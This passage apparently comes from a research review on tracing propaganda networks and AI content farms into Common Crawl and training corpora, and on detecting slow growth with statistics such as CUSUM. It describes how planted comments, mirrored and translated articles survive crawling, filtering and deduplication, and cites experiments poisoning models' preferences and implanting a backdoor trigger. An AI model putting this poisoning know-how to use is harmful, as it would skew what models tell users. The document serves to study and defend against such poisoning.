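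*Baybridge. Anatomy of a chinese information influence ecosystem* (Charon, 2025) describes how two of the firms, Haimai and Haixun, sell placement on bundles of websites to any paying customer. 104 of their overseas bundles are identical. Overseas bundles make up only 2 to 3% of what they offer, since most of their trade is inside China. Charon linked an owner of each firm to Communist Party propaganda bodies in Guangdong province, but at least one of these links rests on a matching name, place and profession, which could be a coincidence.

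The firms' sites also carry Russian propaganda. Among 5,000 articles on one site that supplies articles to the others, the most frequent links were to the Russian state outlets RT and RIA Novosti. When Xi Jinping visited France in May 2024, this site ran a Chinese state media article praising the understanding between the two countries and, a day later, a Russian one headlined "France accused Xi Jinping of humiliating Macron".

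Charon favours the explanation that local officials reward the number of sites and articles, so a contractor earns money whether or not anyone reads them. If so, a network like this can keep growing without any plan to influence foreign readers or language models. An analyst who labelled every page on it as Chinese state text would also mislabel much of the content.

Some content farms spread propaganda, but many have no political client and exist to earn advertising revenue. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month. NewsGuard finds them with AI-detection software and has analysts check the results, so part of the growth may come from better detection. The total is less than 0.01% of the domains in a Common Crawl snapshot,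 but it includes only sites that present themselves as news and information.

### What Common Crawl archived

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) traces these networks towards training data more directly than any of the work above. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the networks' known sites. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest of the real text. It used a base model, which has not been trained as a chatbot, because chatbot training tends to hide what a model has memorised.

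| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda pages | 37 by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, since most are newer than the model |
| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's RRN site | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Archived, but without article text in every page checked | No |
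| Press releases of the kind Glassbridge sites host | Archived with text | Yes, including one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN |

The number of Pravda pages grew more than a thousandfold in a year but remained small. Forty thousand pages over about twelve snapshots is roughly 3,300 per snapshot, or fewer than two in every million pages. DFRLab thinks the crawler began to fetch more of them because the domain had risen in its ranking. That fits the figures, since 3,300 pages is well above the 2022 limit of 1,000 addresses for the lowest-ranked domains.

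Links from other sites may have raised the Pravda network's rank. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A score based only on which sites link to which treats a link in a fact-check the same as an endorsement, so people who expose a network can raise its rank by linking to it. Nobody has shown which links affected the Pravda network's rank.

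The low starting figure may also be misleading, because DFRLab's count appears to cover only news-pravda.com, where the network moved its English-language site from pravda-en.com in mid-2024. If so, the count leaves out anything Common Crawl had archived from the old address, and part of the rise comes from an existing site regaining its place in the crawl under a new name.

The RT result is solid evidence that the model had learned the article, but weaker evidence of how the article reached the training data. Builders usually reduce repeated captures of the same page to one copy, and models rarely recite a text that appears only once in their training data. Llama's training data therefore probably contained more than one copy, either because other websites carried the article or because Meta's deduplication missed some copies. RT is also an openly state-run broadcaster, so the result concerns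 ordinary state media, not a covert network. The route of the CGTN release is also uncertain, because DFRLab credits it to PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes to many sites, and the model may have learned it from any of them.

DFRLab takes the failure to reproduce RRN's pages as a sign that pages in Common Crawl do not always enter a model's training data. Another possible explanation is that the model trained on the pages once and learned something from them but cannot recite them. Common Crawl saved the Glassbridge pages as empty templates because they load their articles with a script after the page opens, and its crawler does not run scripts.

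The audit tested one model, with a December 2023 knowledge cutoff, on a small number of articles. DFRLab acknowledges that the method cannot reconstruct a training corpus, yet it claims without testing that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers. It also cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment implanted a hidden trigger and did not change the model's views on a subject.

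### From the archive to a finished corpus

Some of the few searches of finished corpora have found relevant text, such as Chinese state-coordinated material in the multilingual corpus CulturaX. The largest search for Pravda material is less informative than it looks. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 against a list of 306 domains linked to the network, leaving out English text to save computing time. The search found 1.97 million matching documents for 2024 alone.

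More than two-thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukrainska Pravda is a leading independent Ukrainian news outlet, and Slovakia has a daily newspaper called Pravda, so the list probably included ordinary newspapers. The dates also suggest this, because Brandizzi counted 880,000 documents for 2020, three years before the first Pravda sites for Western readers opened. In a further analysis, Brandizzi found that only about 2.68% of the matching documents were "hardcore propaganda".

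Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered corpus from Nvidia, and found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality part, compared with 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda. But if many of the matches were newspaper articles, a working quality filter would produce the same result. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to check the domain list by hand and repeat the search.

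### Comments on other people's sites

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured survival through a whole pipeline, for a different kind of material. They asked how often a comment posted under someone else's article would end up in a training corpus. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous stage has succeeded:

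*P*(included) = *P*(page takes comments) × *P*(comment is extracted) × *P*(page passes the filters)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4%. They posted nothing on live websites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with their own text and ran the extraction program used for Olmo 3. The comment survived in 71.9% of cases. They then applied Olmo 3's filters. The general rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, which comes to about 5.5%. The whole chain is

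0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Out of 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 have comment sections, about 244 of those keep the comment text after extraction, and 13 of those (about 5%) pass filtering and reach the corpus. Genuine comments passed filtering only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were not specifically removing planted text.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. But someone would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section to reach that level. The 3.4% is probably too high, because the researchers detected comment software without checking whether each site would accept a stranger's post. The filtering figures come from a single pipeline.

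They also found that online advertisements have almost no chance of entering a corpus built from Common Crawl. The crawler misses them because they load by script, as Glassbridge's articles did.

### What remained after training

Graf and colleagues then trained models to test whether such text in a corpus has any effect. They wrote short question-and-answer texts that favoured one of two rivals (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) and mixed them into ordinary web text at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The models had from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After pretraining, the researchers gave each model instruction tuning, a shorter stage that teaches it to respond as an assistant, using data that contained no planted text.

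They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table lists the change, in percentage points, from a model of the same size trained without planted text.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
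| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text had a clear effect on models of every size. At the lowest dose, the effect was stronger in larger models, but those models also trained on more text. The largest trained on about 520,000 planted tokens at that dose and the smallest on about 26,000, so model size alone may not explain the difference.

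Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Planted text looks more like ordinary prose without question-and-answer labels, and the effect of this unlabeled text on the 1.3-billion-parameter model vanished after tuning. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test questions per pair of rivals, so remaining shifts of two or three points may be due to chance.

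These results suggest that tests on base models overstate what users of a finished chatbot would notice. It is unclear how far this holds for leading systems, because they are hundreds of times larger and are tuned for much longer. A preference between two car makers may also behave differently from a belief about a war.

The doses tested are high compared with what is known about Pravda. If all 40,000 archived English pages had entered a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, at an assumed 500 tokens each, they would make up about 0.0003% of it, a third of the lowest dose tested. Those pages would also cover many subjects, whereas the planted texts repeated one preference. But the network could supply a much larger share of the text on a subject that few other sites cover.

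### Why the comment figure does not apply to a network's own sites

The 0.13% from the HALFLIFE chain does not apply to Pravda's 3.6 million articles. The largest reduction in that chain comes from the scarcity of pages that accept comments, whereas a network that owns its sites can publish on every page of them. But it still has to get the crawler to visit those pages. HALFLIFE leaves that stage out, because Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. DFRLab found that the number of pages on the English Pravda site was growing much faster than the number in the archive.

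Filters score whole pages, so whether a planted comment passes depends mainly on the article on the same page, which somebody else wrote. On a network's own site, the filters score the network's article instead. Its chance of passing could be higher or lower than 5.5%, and no one has published a measurement for Pravda's pages.

Pages on one network tend to pass or fail filtering together, while comments on thousands of unrelated sites pass or fail more or less independently. A single blocklist entry can remove all of news-pravda.com, and one choice of page design emptied the Glassbridge pages. An average survival rate is a poor predictor for such a network, because a given corpus may keep almost none or almost all of what the crawler collected.

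### Mirrors, translations and duplicate removal

Pravda sites often carry many copies of the same article. The American Sunlight Project found identical English pages on the sites for North Korea and Syria, and the operator multiplied such copies by adding an English option to most sites. The project considered it unknown whether AI developers remove duplicates. That is largely true for closed models, but builders of openly documented corpora routinely remove them. Deduplication can reduce dozens of identical copies to one, so the network's article count greatly overstates how much text it could add to such a corpus.

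Extra copies still raise the chance that at least one enters the archive. Suppose the crawler has a 5% chance of fetching any given page. An article on one site then has a 5% chance of entering the archive, while the same article on twenty sites has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the fetches are independent. Removing duplicates afterwards still leaves one copy, so the article keeps this advantage. *FineWeb2* also used the number of copies, together with quality, to decide how often to repeat a text in training, so a widely mirrored article could regain some of the weight it lost when duplicates were removed.

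Duplicate removal usually compares the wording of texts rather than their meaning. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number found in either, and treats the texts as copies if the result is above a threshold, often about 0.8. Suppose two programs translate the same Russian report into English and agree on 98% of the words. A run matches only if all five words match, so about 90% of the runs match and the score is 0.82, which is high enough to count as a copy. If the programs agree on only 90% of the words, 59% of the runs match and the score falls to 0.42. The method would then keep both versions, even though a reader would recognise them as the same report.

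Translations into different languages share almost no runs of text, and builders of multilingual corpora usually sort pages by language before they look for copies. An article published in forty languages can therefore survive in all forty versions in a multilingual corpus. An English-only corpus like Olmo 3's keeps at most the English versions. Duplicate removal also misses planted comments, because each sits on a different page and the pages as a whole are not near-copies. Graf and colleagues found that duplicate removal made no difference to the comments' survival.

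Some corpus builders also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that the rewriting destroyed planted nonsense strings and repeated commands but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A search for the original wording would no longer find the rewritten text.

The order of blocking and deduplication also matters. The Olmo 3 team applied its blocklist before removing duplicates, so blocking a mirror would leave the original article in place. If a builder removes duplicates first and happens to keep the mirror's copy, blocking the mirror afterwards deletes the article from the corpus. A local newspaper's reporting could disappear this way because a propaganda site had copied it. Charon recounts that researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found more than 100 sites run by Haimai that mixed propaganda with articles copied from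 real local media.

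## How is the source mix measured and compared between crawls?

To follow a network between snapshots, an analyst has to decide what counts as a source, what total to compare the network with, and how to summarise the change. These decisions can make the same network seem to grow, shrink or hold steady.

### What counts as one source

Pages are the easiest unit to count, because Common Crawl's index lists the address of every page in a snapshot. But page counts go up whenever someone copies an article, and they don't show who published it. To track publishers, an analyst can group pages by host (such as sport.example.com), by registered domain (the part that someone buys, such as example.com) or by operator (whoever runs the sites).

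Counting sources by host and by registered domain can give opposite results. After the Pravda network moved to subdomains, a count by registered domain would have shown dozens of sources disappearing and one growing large, while a count by host would have shown about as many sources as before, under new names. Counting by registered domain can also group unrelated authors together, since thousands may publish on one blogging platform.

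The operator is the most useful unit for studying a campaign, but crawls don't record it. Analysts therefore need a list that links domains to operators, and mistakes in that list affect every figure calculated from it, as probably happened in Brandizzi's search for Pravda documents. The list grows as investigators find more sites. If they add fifty domains in March and the analyst uses the new list only from then on, the network will seem to grow suddenly that month. Recounting every earlier snapshot with the new list avoids this error.

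Without such a list, an operator with hundreds of domains is hard to notice. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted the documents on each registered domain in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl text. About 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. An operator who puts 40,000 pages on one domain will appear near the top of a ranking by size. If the operator spreads them over 200 domains, each domain has only 200 pages and is one of millions of small sites.

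Whole sites can be easier to classify than single pages. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) ran an AI-text detector on at least 15 pages per site and classified each site by its spread of scores. This method correctly classified all 120 test sites as AI-written or human-written, although many single pages had ambiguous scores. It flagged 4.30% of 10,479 randomly chosen Common Crawl sites as mostly AI-written. Among the sites that the crawler first visited in 2024 or 2025, it flagged 10.08%. It also flagged 1.22% of the sites whose pages all predated ChatGPT, so some of its results are false alarms. It cannot assess sites with fewer than 15 pages of ordinary prose.

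### What total to compare it with

In a hypothetical example, a network grows from 4,000 pages to 40,000 between two crawls of about 2 billion pages each. All its pages are on one subject and in one language. That subject starts with 400,000 pages, including the network's, and nobody else adds or removes any. The network's share of the whole crawl rises from 0.0002% to 0.002%, while its share of the subject's pages rises from 1% to about 9% (40,000 of 436,000).

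The result also depends on whether the analyst counts pages or text. If the network's articles average 500 tokens and the other pages on the subject average 1,000, the network ends with 4.8% of the subject's tokens. Some archived pages, like the empty Glassbridge templates, have almost no text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures in 71 Common Crawl snapshots yielded at least 500 characters of main text.

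Curation changes the shares again. If it keeps 20% of the invented network's pages and 10% of the others, the network ends with 17% of the remaining pages on the subject, or 5% if the two rates are swapped. Filters also change how much of a corpus covers each subject. Wettig and colleagues found that politics made up 7.9% of their text before quality filtering, 8.5% after the filter used for FineWeb-Edu, and 12.4% after the one used for DCLM.

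A published percentage can change greatly depending on which pages are counted in the total. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) applied an AI-text detector to 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. According to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026), 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release showed significant AI involvement, but the figure fell to 9.6% when older pages were included.

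The text left after curation is the best guide to what a model will learn from, but the archived pages are better for regular monitoring because they are public and the same for everyone. Analysts have to measure the source mix against the same kind of total in every snapshot.

### How to summarise the change

The share of domains never seen before is easy to calculate, but it depends on how far back the record goes, so the analyst should use the same look-back period for every crawl. Common Crawl publishes counts of distinct addresses over windows of up to twelve crawls, which Paris and colleagues used to study turnover. That turnover keeps the share of new domains high in every snapshot. The measure also gives a new domain with one page the same weight as one with 10,000.

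New text is common too. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, compared a 2024 crawl of South Slavic websites with one from 2021 and 2022 that used nearly the same software. On average, 82% of the texts in the newer crawl had no close copy in the older one. Comparing texts this way takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also fitted a formula that estimates the percentage of shared texts from the percentage of shared addresses:

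shared texts = 1.347 + 1.216 × shared addresses

If 15% of addresses recur, about 20% of the texts should too. The formula behind this estimate is based on only seven pairs of corpora, so it is a rough guide at best for other parts of the web.

A concentration index measures how far a few sources dominate. One common version adds up the squares of the sources' shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of sources, which is 10 for ten sources of equal size and close to 1 when one source supplies nearly everything. Suppose the invented network has 200 domains and shares its subject with 1,000 other, equally sized publishers. If the network counts as one source, its growth cuts the effective number from 926 to 108. If each of its domains counts separately, the number rises from 1,020 to 1,153 because the pages now look more evenly spread, and an analyst would conclude that the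 subject had become more diverse.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two whole mixes. Let *p*ᵢ be a source's share in the first snapshot, *q*ᵢ its share in the second, and *m*ᵢ the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all sources, and a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 bits if the mixes are identical and 1 bit if they have no source in common. It also works when a source appears in only one of the snapshots, which happens all the time in crawl data.

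The simplest comparison for the invented network divides the mix into the network and everything else. Within its subject, the network's share rises from 0.01 to about 0.092, while the share of everything else falls from 0.99 to about 0.908. The first sum is 0.037 and the second is 0.020, so the divergence, which is their average, is about 0.03 bits. For the whole crawl, the divergence is about 0.000006 bits, more than 4,000 times smaller.

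Ordinary drift easily hides a change that small. In Visokay and colleagues' data, English-only pages fell from 39.0% of pages with text in 2019 to 35.9% in 2026. If the mix is split into English-only pages and everything else, this modest drop comes to 0.0007 bits, more than a hundred times the network's effect on the whole crawl.

Counting each domain separately adds more noise, because a domain that appears in only one snapshot adds half its share to the divergence. If 5% of the pages in each snapshot come from domains missing from the other, turnover alone contributes 0.05 bits. That is more than the network's growth contributes even within its own subject, so the calculation needs to treat the network's domains as one group.

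### Why monitoring has to go by topic and language

A tenfold rise that barely shows in the whole crawl is obvious within its subject. Analysts therefore have to monitor each contested topic separately in each language. They then need to test the whole series of snapshots to decide whether a particular rise is unusual.

A network of a given size makes up a larger share of the text in languages that have little of it. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' 2024 collection holds about 790,000 texts in Montenegrin. If the invented network published in Montenegrin and all 40,000 of its pages entered that collection, they would make up about 5% of it, and their share of the texts on a single subject could be higher.

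A small language also makes it practical to check the largest sites by hand. The team inspected the 250 domains with the most texts in some of its 2024 corpora and found that mostly machine-generated or otherwise poor sites supplied 15% of all texts, compared with 1% in the earlier crawl. The earlier inspection covered only Slovenian and Croatian, so the choice of languages may explain part of the difference.

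Software that sorts pages by language often confuses Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, whose speakers largely understand each other. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues point out that FineWeb2 has no Montenegrin category and contains much more Bosnian than Serbian, which doesn't match the number of speakers. A monitor that relied on these language labels could count a Serbian-language network under the wrong language.

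General-purpose samples are too small to find a network like our invented example. Visokay and colleagues analysed about 72,000 pages per snapshot. A random sample of that size would contain, on average, 0.14 of the network's pages at the start and 1.4 at the end. An analyst who already knows the network's domains can use the index to count its pages exactly, without opening any of them.

Counting the pages on the invented subject requires the text itself, and one snapshot takes up about 75 terabytes. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* describes a way to process less of it. Common Crawl divides each archive into 100 segments, and the method identifies the segments whose pages most resemble the whole archive. A single segment of a 2-billion-page crawl holds about 20 million pages, and about 4,000 of them would be on the subject.

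### How pages get their topic labels

Running a large language model on billions of pages would cost too much, so researchers use one to train a much smaller classifier. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer this way. They wrote descriptions of 24 topics and asked Llama 3.1 405B to choose the best match for each of 100,000 web pages, shuffling the topics each time so that their order wouldn't bias the choice. They then trained a 140-million-parameter classifier, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 of the 405B model's labels. The classifier reads each page's address as well as its text.

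It agreed with the large model on 93.5% of test pages, and on 87.1% of those in the worst topic. These figures exclude the 14% of pages on which the large model was less than 75% confident, and they measure agreement with a model, not with human readers.

The 24 topics are too broad for tracking one dispute. Politics includes geopolitics, elections, protests and social issues. If it makes up 7.9% of a 2-billion-page crawl, it covers 158 million pages, and the invented network ends with only 0.025% of them. The divergence within Politics is about 0.00008 bits. An analyst would need a second, narrower classifier to pick out pages on a subject such as the status of Taiwan. Wettig and colleagues suggest that their method could also build such subtopics.

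*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, provides ready-made labels on a larger scale. A small model labelled every document in a 24-trillion-token corpus by topic, format, complexity and quality, so an analyst can select documents on a subject with a simple database query.

Other languages need other classifiers, because Wettig and colleagues built theirs on a model for English. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used a multilingual classifier that sorts text into 17 news topics. It scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed pages and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Its developers had tested it only on news, so the team reported topics only for pages that another classifier had labelled as news.

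A classifier that uses web addresses may label the same articles differently after a network moves to a new domain, which would change the network's topic share. Wettig and colleagues also trained a version that doesn't use addresses, which is slightly less accurate but avoids this problem.

### How labelling errors enter the result

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of relevant pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of irrelevant pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true share of relevant pages is *p*, the flagged share *f* is

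*f* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the simple correction:

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) applies it to COVID antibody surveys and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work.

For a narrow subject, most of the flagged pages may be false alarms. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the pages on the invented subject and wrongly flags 0.1% of other pages. At the start, it will flag 360,000 relevant pages and about 2 million irrelevant ones. The network's topic share then seems to rise from 0.15% to 1.5%, when it really rises from 1% to 9%.

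The correction can recover the true number of pages on the subject only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. An analyst who believed it was 99.92% when it was really 99.90% would estimate about 845,000 pages instead of 400,000. The samples used to measure sensitivity and specificity add uncertainty to the estimate, as does the main sample. For a rare subject, checking more irrelevant pages by hand may therefore improve the estimate more than classifying more of the crawl.

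Classification errors can matter less when comparing snapshots. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI in drug discovery, shows that if both samples have the same error rates, the false alarms cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other. What remains is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so dividing by that factor corrects it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the simple correction on pairs of peer-review comments and lists constant error rates as an assumption, but that assumption can fail badly on the web.

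### Measuring AI-generated text in 71 snapshots

Visokay and colleagues' study is a good model for measuring changes in the web's composition. It tracks AI-generated text, much of which is unrelated to propaganda, but measuring a propaganda network's share of web text involves the same problems of sampling and error.

The researchers sorted the domains in each snapshot into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by how many others link to it and how well linked those are. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier and random samples from the other five, for a total of 20,000 domains per snapshot, then picked pages at random within each domain. A plain random sample would have contained too few pages from the best-linked sites to compare the tiers. The full sample covers January 2019 to August 2026 and has 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains.

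The researchers ran one AI-text detector, an open version of Pangram, on every page, and a second one on pages containing English. They measured false alarms on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web held very little text from language models, so they could treat nearly every flag as a mistake. They had set Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human-written text in standard test collections, where it detected 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. On real web pages, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

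The simple correction shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the detector flags 30% of the pages in a group. If they are English-only, the true share is

(0.30 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.255 / 0.680 = 37.5%

If they are bilingual, it is

(0.30 + 0.715 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.715 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.440 = 3.4%

If the detector flagged only 20% of bilingual pages, the formula would give −19%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate.

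Visokay and colleagues avoided such results with a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the true share together. The model lets false-alarm rates vary with language, link tier, domain ending and text length. They had deliberately sampled well-linked sites more heavily, so they then reweighted the groups to match each group's actual page count in each snapshot.

By August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text contained AI-generated or AI-edited material. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It ranged from 11.6% in the best-linked tier to 27.5% in the least-linked tier.

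The two least-linked tiers accounted for 78.8% of the rise in AI text since December 2021. They also held 70.5% of the pages, so they would have accounted for most of the rise even if AI text had spread evenly.

The researchers also checked whether these tiers contributed so much because AI text became more common within them or because the tiers themselves grew. For each tier, they used the identity

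change in contribution = average page share × change in AI share + average AI share × change in page share

The two tiers added 17.1 percentage points to the total, 15.7 from the first term and 1.4 from the second. The same calculation could show whether a propaganda network's share grew within its subjects or whether those subjects took up more of the crawl.

The estimates for other languages are less reliable. The detector's sensitivity outside English was only 0.363 on text from 2023-era models, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered. The model also doesn't account for the tendency of pages on the same site to resemble each other, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the stated 22.9% to 24.4%.

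Pew Research Center's figure for English pages, 9.6%, is much lower, though Pew used the same archive and the same open detector. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in Visokay and colleagues' English-only sample, so the two teams must have applied the detector differently. Correcting Pew's figure for that 1% false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 0.725 raises it to only about 12%. Pew's stricter setting probably missed more AI text, and different dates and definitions may explain some of the gap. Both studies found a steep rise, so the upward trend is more certain than the share of AI text.

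Researchers could adapt the pre-2022 check to study a network of sites. If the sites all opened in 2023, any page in a 2020 snapshot that a domain list or classifier assigns to them must be a mistake. The number of such pages would show how often the list or classifier raises false alarms on the kind of text it has to sort.

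## How can a rise be detected when every monthly step is too small to notice?

The invented network in the previous section grew tenfold between two crawls, which is easy to see within its subject. An operator who spread the same growth over several years would be much harder to catch. Suppose a group of sites supplies 2% of the pages on one subject in one language (its topic share) and gains 0.1 percentage points with every crawl. An analyst samples 5,000 pages on the subject from each snapshot. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

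√(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0020, or about 0.2 percentage points

Each monthly step is therefore only half as large as the error in a single measurement.

### Why the last snapshot is a poor yardstick

Comparing each snapshot with the one before makes a rise even harder to detect, because both measurements contain errors. The standard error of the difference is 0.28 points, so a step of 0.1 points is 0.36 standard errors, while a common threshold for raising an alarm is three. After two years the group's share would have more than doubled, to 4.4%, but the chance that any of the 24 monthly comparisons had reached three standard errors would be less than one in ten.

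Averaging several earlier snapshots reduces the error, but not enough to detect the rise. From the third crawl on, the mean of the previous three lies 0.2 points below the current share, which is about 0.9 standard errors of that difference. The gap stays that size however long the rise continues, because the average rises along with the share.

### The cumulative sum test

Factory inspectors faced a similar problem when a machine slowly went out of adjustment. Walter Shewhart's control charts, from the 1920s, raise an alarm when one measurement falls outside preset limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this makes small changes very slow to detect, because the rule ignores all the earlier measurements. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, has three parts:

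- The statistic *S* is a running total of how far the measurements lie above a reference level.
- The allowance *k* is an amount subtracted at each step, so that ordinary noise does not build up.
- The threshold *h* is the total at which the test raises an alarm.

If *x*ₙ is the share in crawl *n*, the analyst first expresses its distance from the reference in standard errors, *z*ₙ = (*x*ₙ − reference) / standard error. The total is then

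*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0

The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up a credit that hides a later rise.

The table follows the example with a fixed reference of 2%, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. It shows the path expected without sampling error. All columns after the second are in standard errors.

| Crawl | Topic share | Above previous crawl | Above mean of previous three | Above fixed 2% | CUSUM total |
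|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.36 | 0.87 | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.36 | 0.87 | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.87 | 2.53 | 5.08 |

The total crosses the threshold on the fifth crawl. In practice, sampling error would move the alarm a crawl or two in either direction.

Much of the improvement comes from using a fixed reference. An analyst who compared each crawl separately with 2% would find a difference of three standard errors on the sixth crawl, one crawl later than CUSUM would detect the rise. Adding up evidence across crawls helps more when a share rises slightly and then stays level. If the group's share rose to 2.2% and stayed there, the three-standard-error rule would take about 44 crawls on average to detect the change, and CUSUM would take about 10.

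An operator who grows the group more slowly can go longer before being detected, but does not reach a larger share by then. At 0.02 percentage points per crawl instead of 0.1, the expected path crosses the threshold on the fifteenth crawl, when the group's share is only 2.3%.

### Fewer false alarms mean longer delays

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. Some sensors collect 60 observations in a second, but monthly crawls would take five years.

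The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound for CUSUM, *e* to the power of the threshold. The bound applies when the analyst builds the total from likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each measurement is with and without the change. The calculation in the example does this for a shift of one standard error and normally distributed errors. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees an average of at least 148 crawls between false alarms. The true average is about 930 monthly crawls, or 77 years.

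For a shift of one standard error, each doubling of the average number of crawls between false alarms delays detection by only about 1.4 crawls.

The allowance determines which changes the test detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting it to half the size of the shift that the analyst most wants to catch. An allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. Mathematicians have proved that no test with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM in detecting a sudden change to a known new level. The proof doesn't cover a gradual rise, which CUSUM can still detect, although it may not be the best test for it.

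Larger samples speed up detection only slightly. Sampling 20,000 pages per crawl halves the standard error, but the expected path crosses the threshold just one crawl earlier, on the fourth.

The reference level needs to be accurate, because any error in it is added to the total at every crawl. An estimate from twelve earlier snapshots of 5,000 pages each has a standard error of about 0.06 points. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the average time between false alarms falls from 930 crawls to about 110.

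### When pages come and go by the site

The figure of 0.2 points assumes 5,000 independent pages. Pages from the same domain are not independent, because a domain list assigns either all of them to the group or none. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

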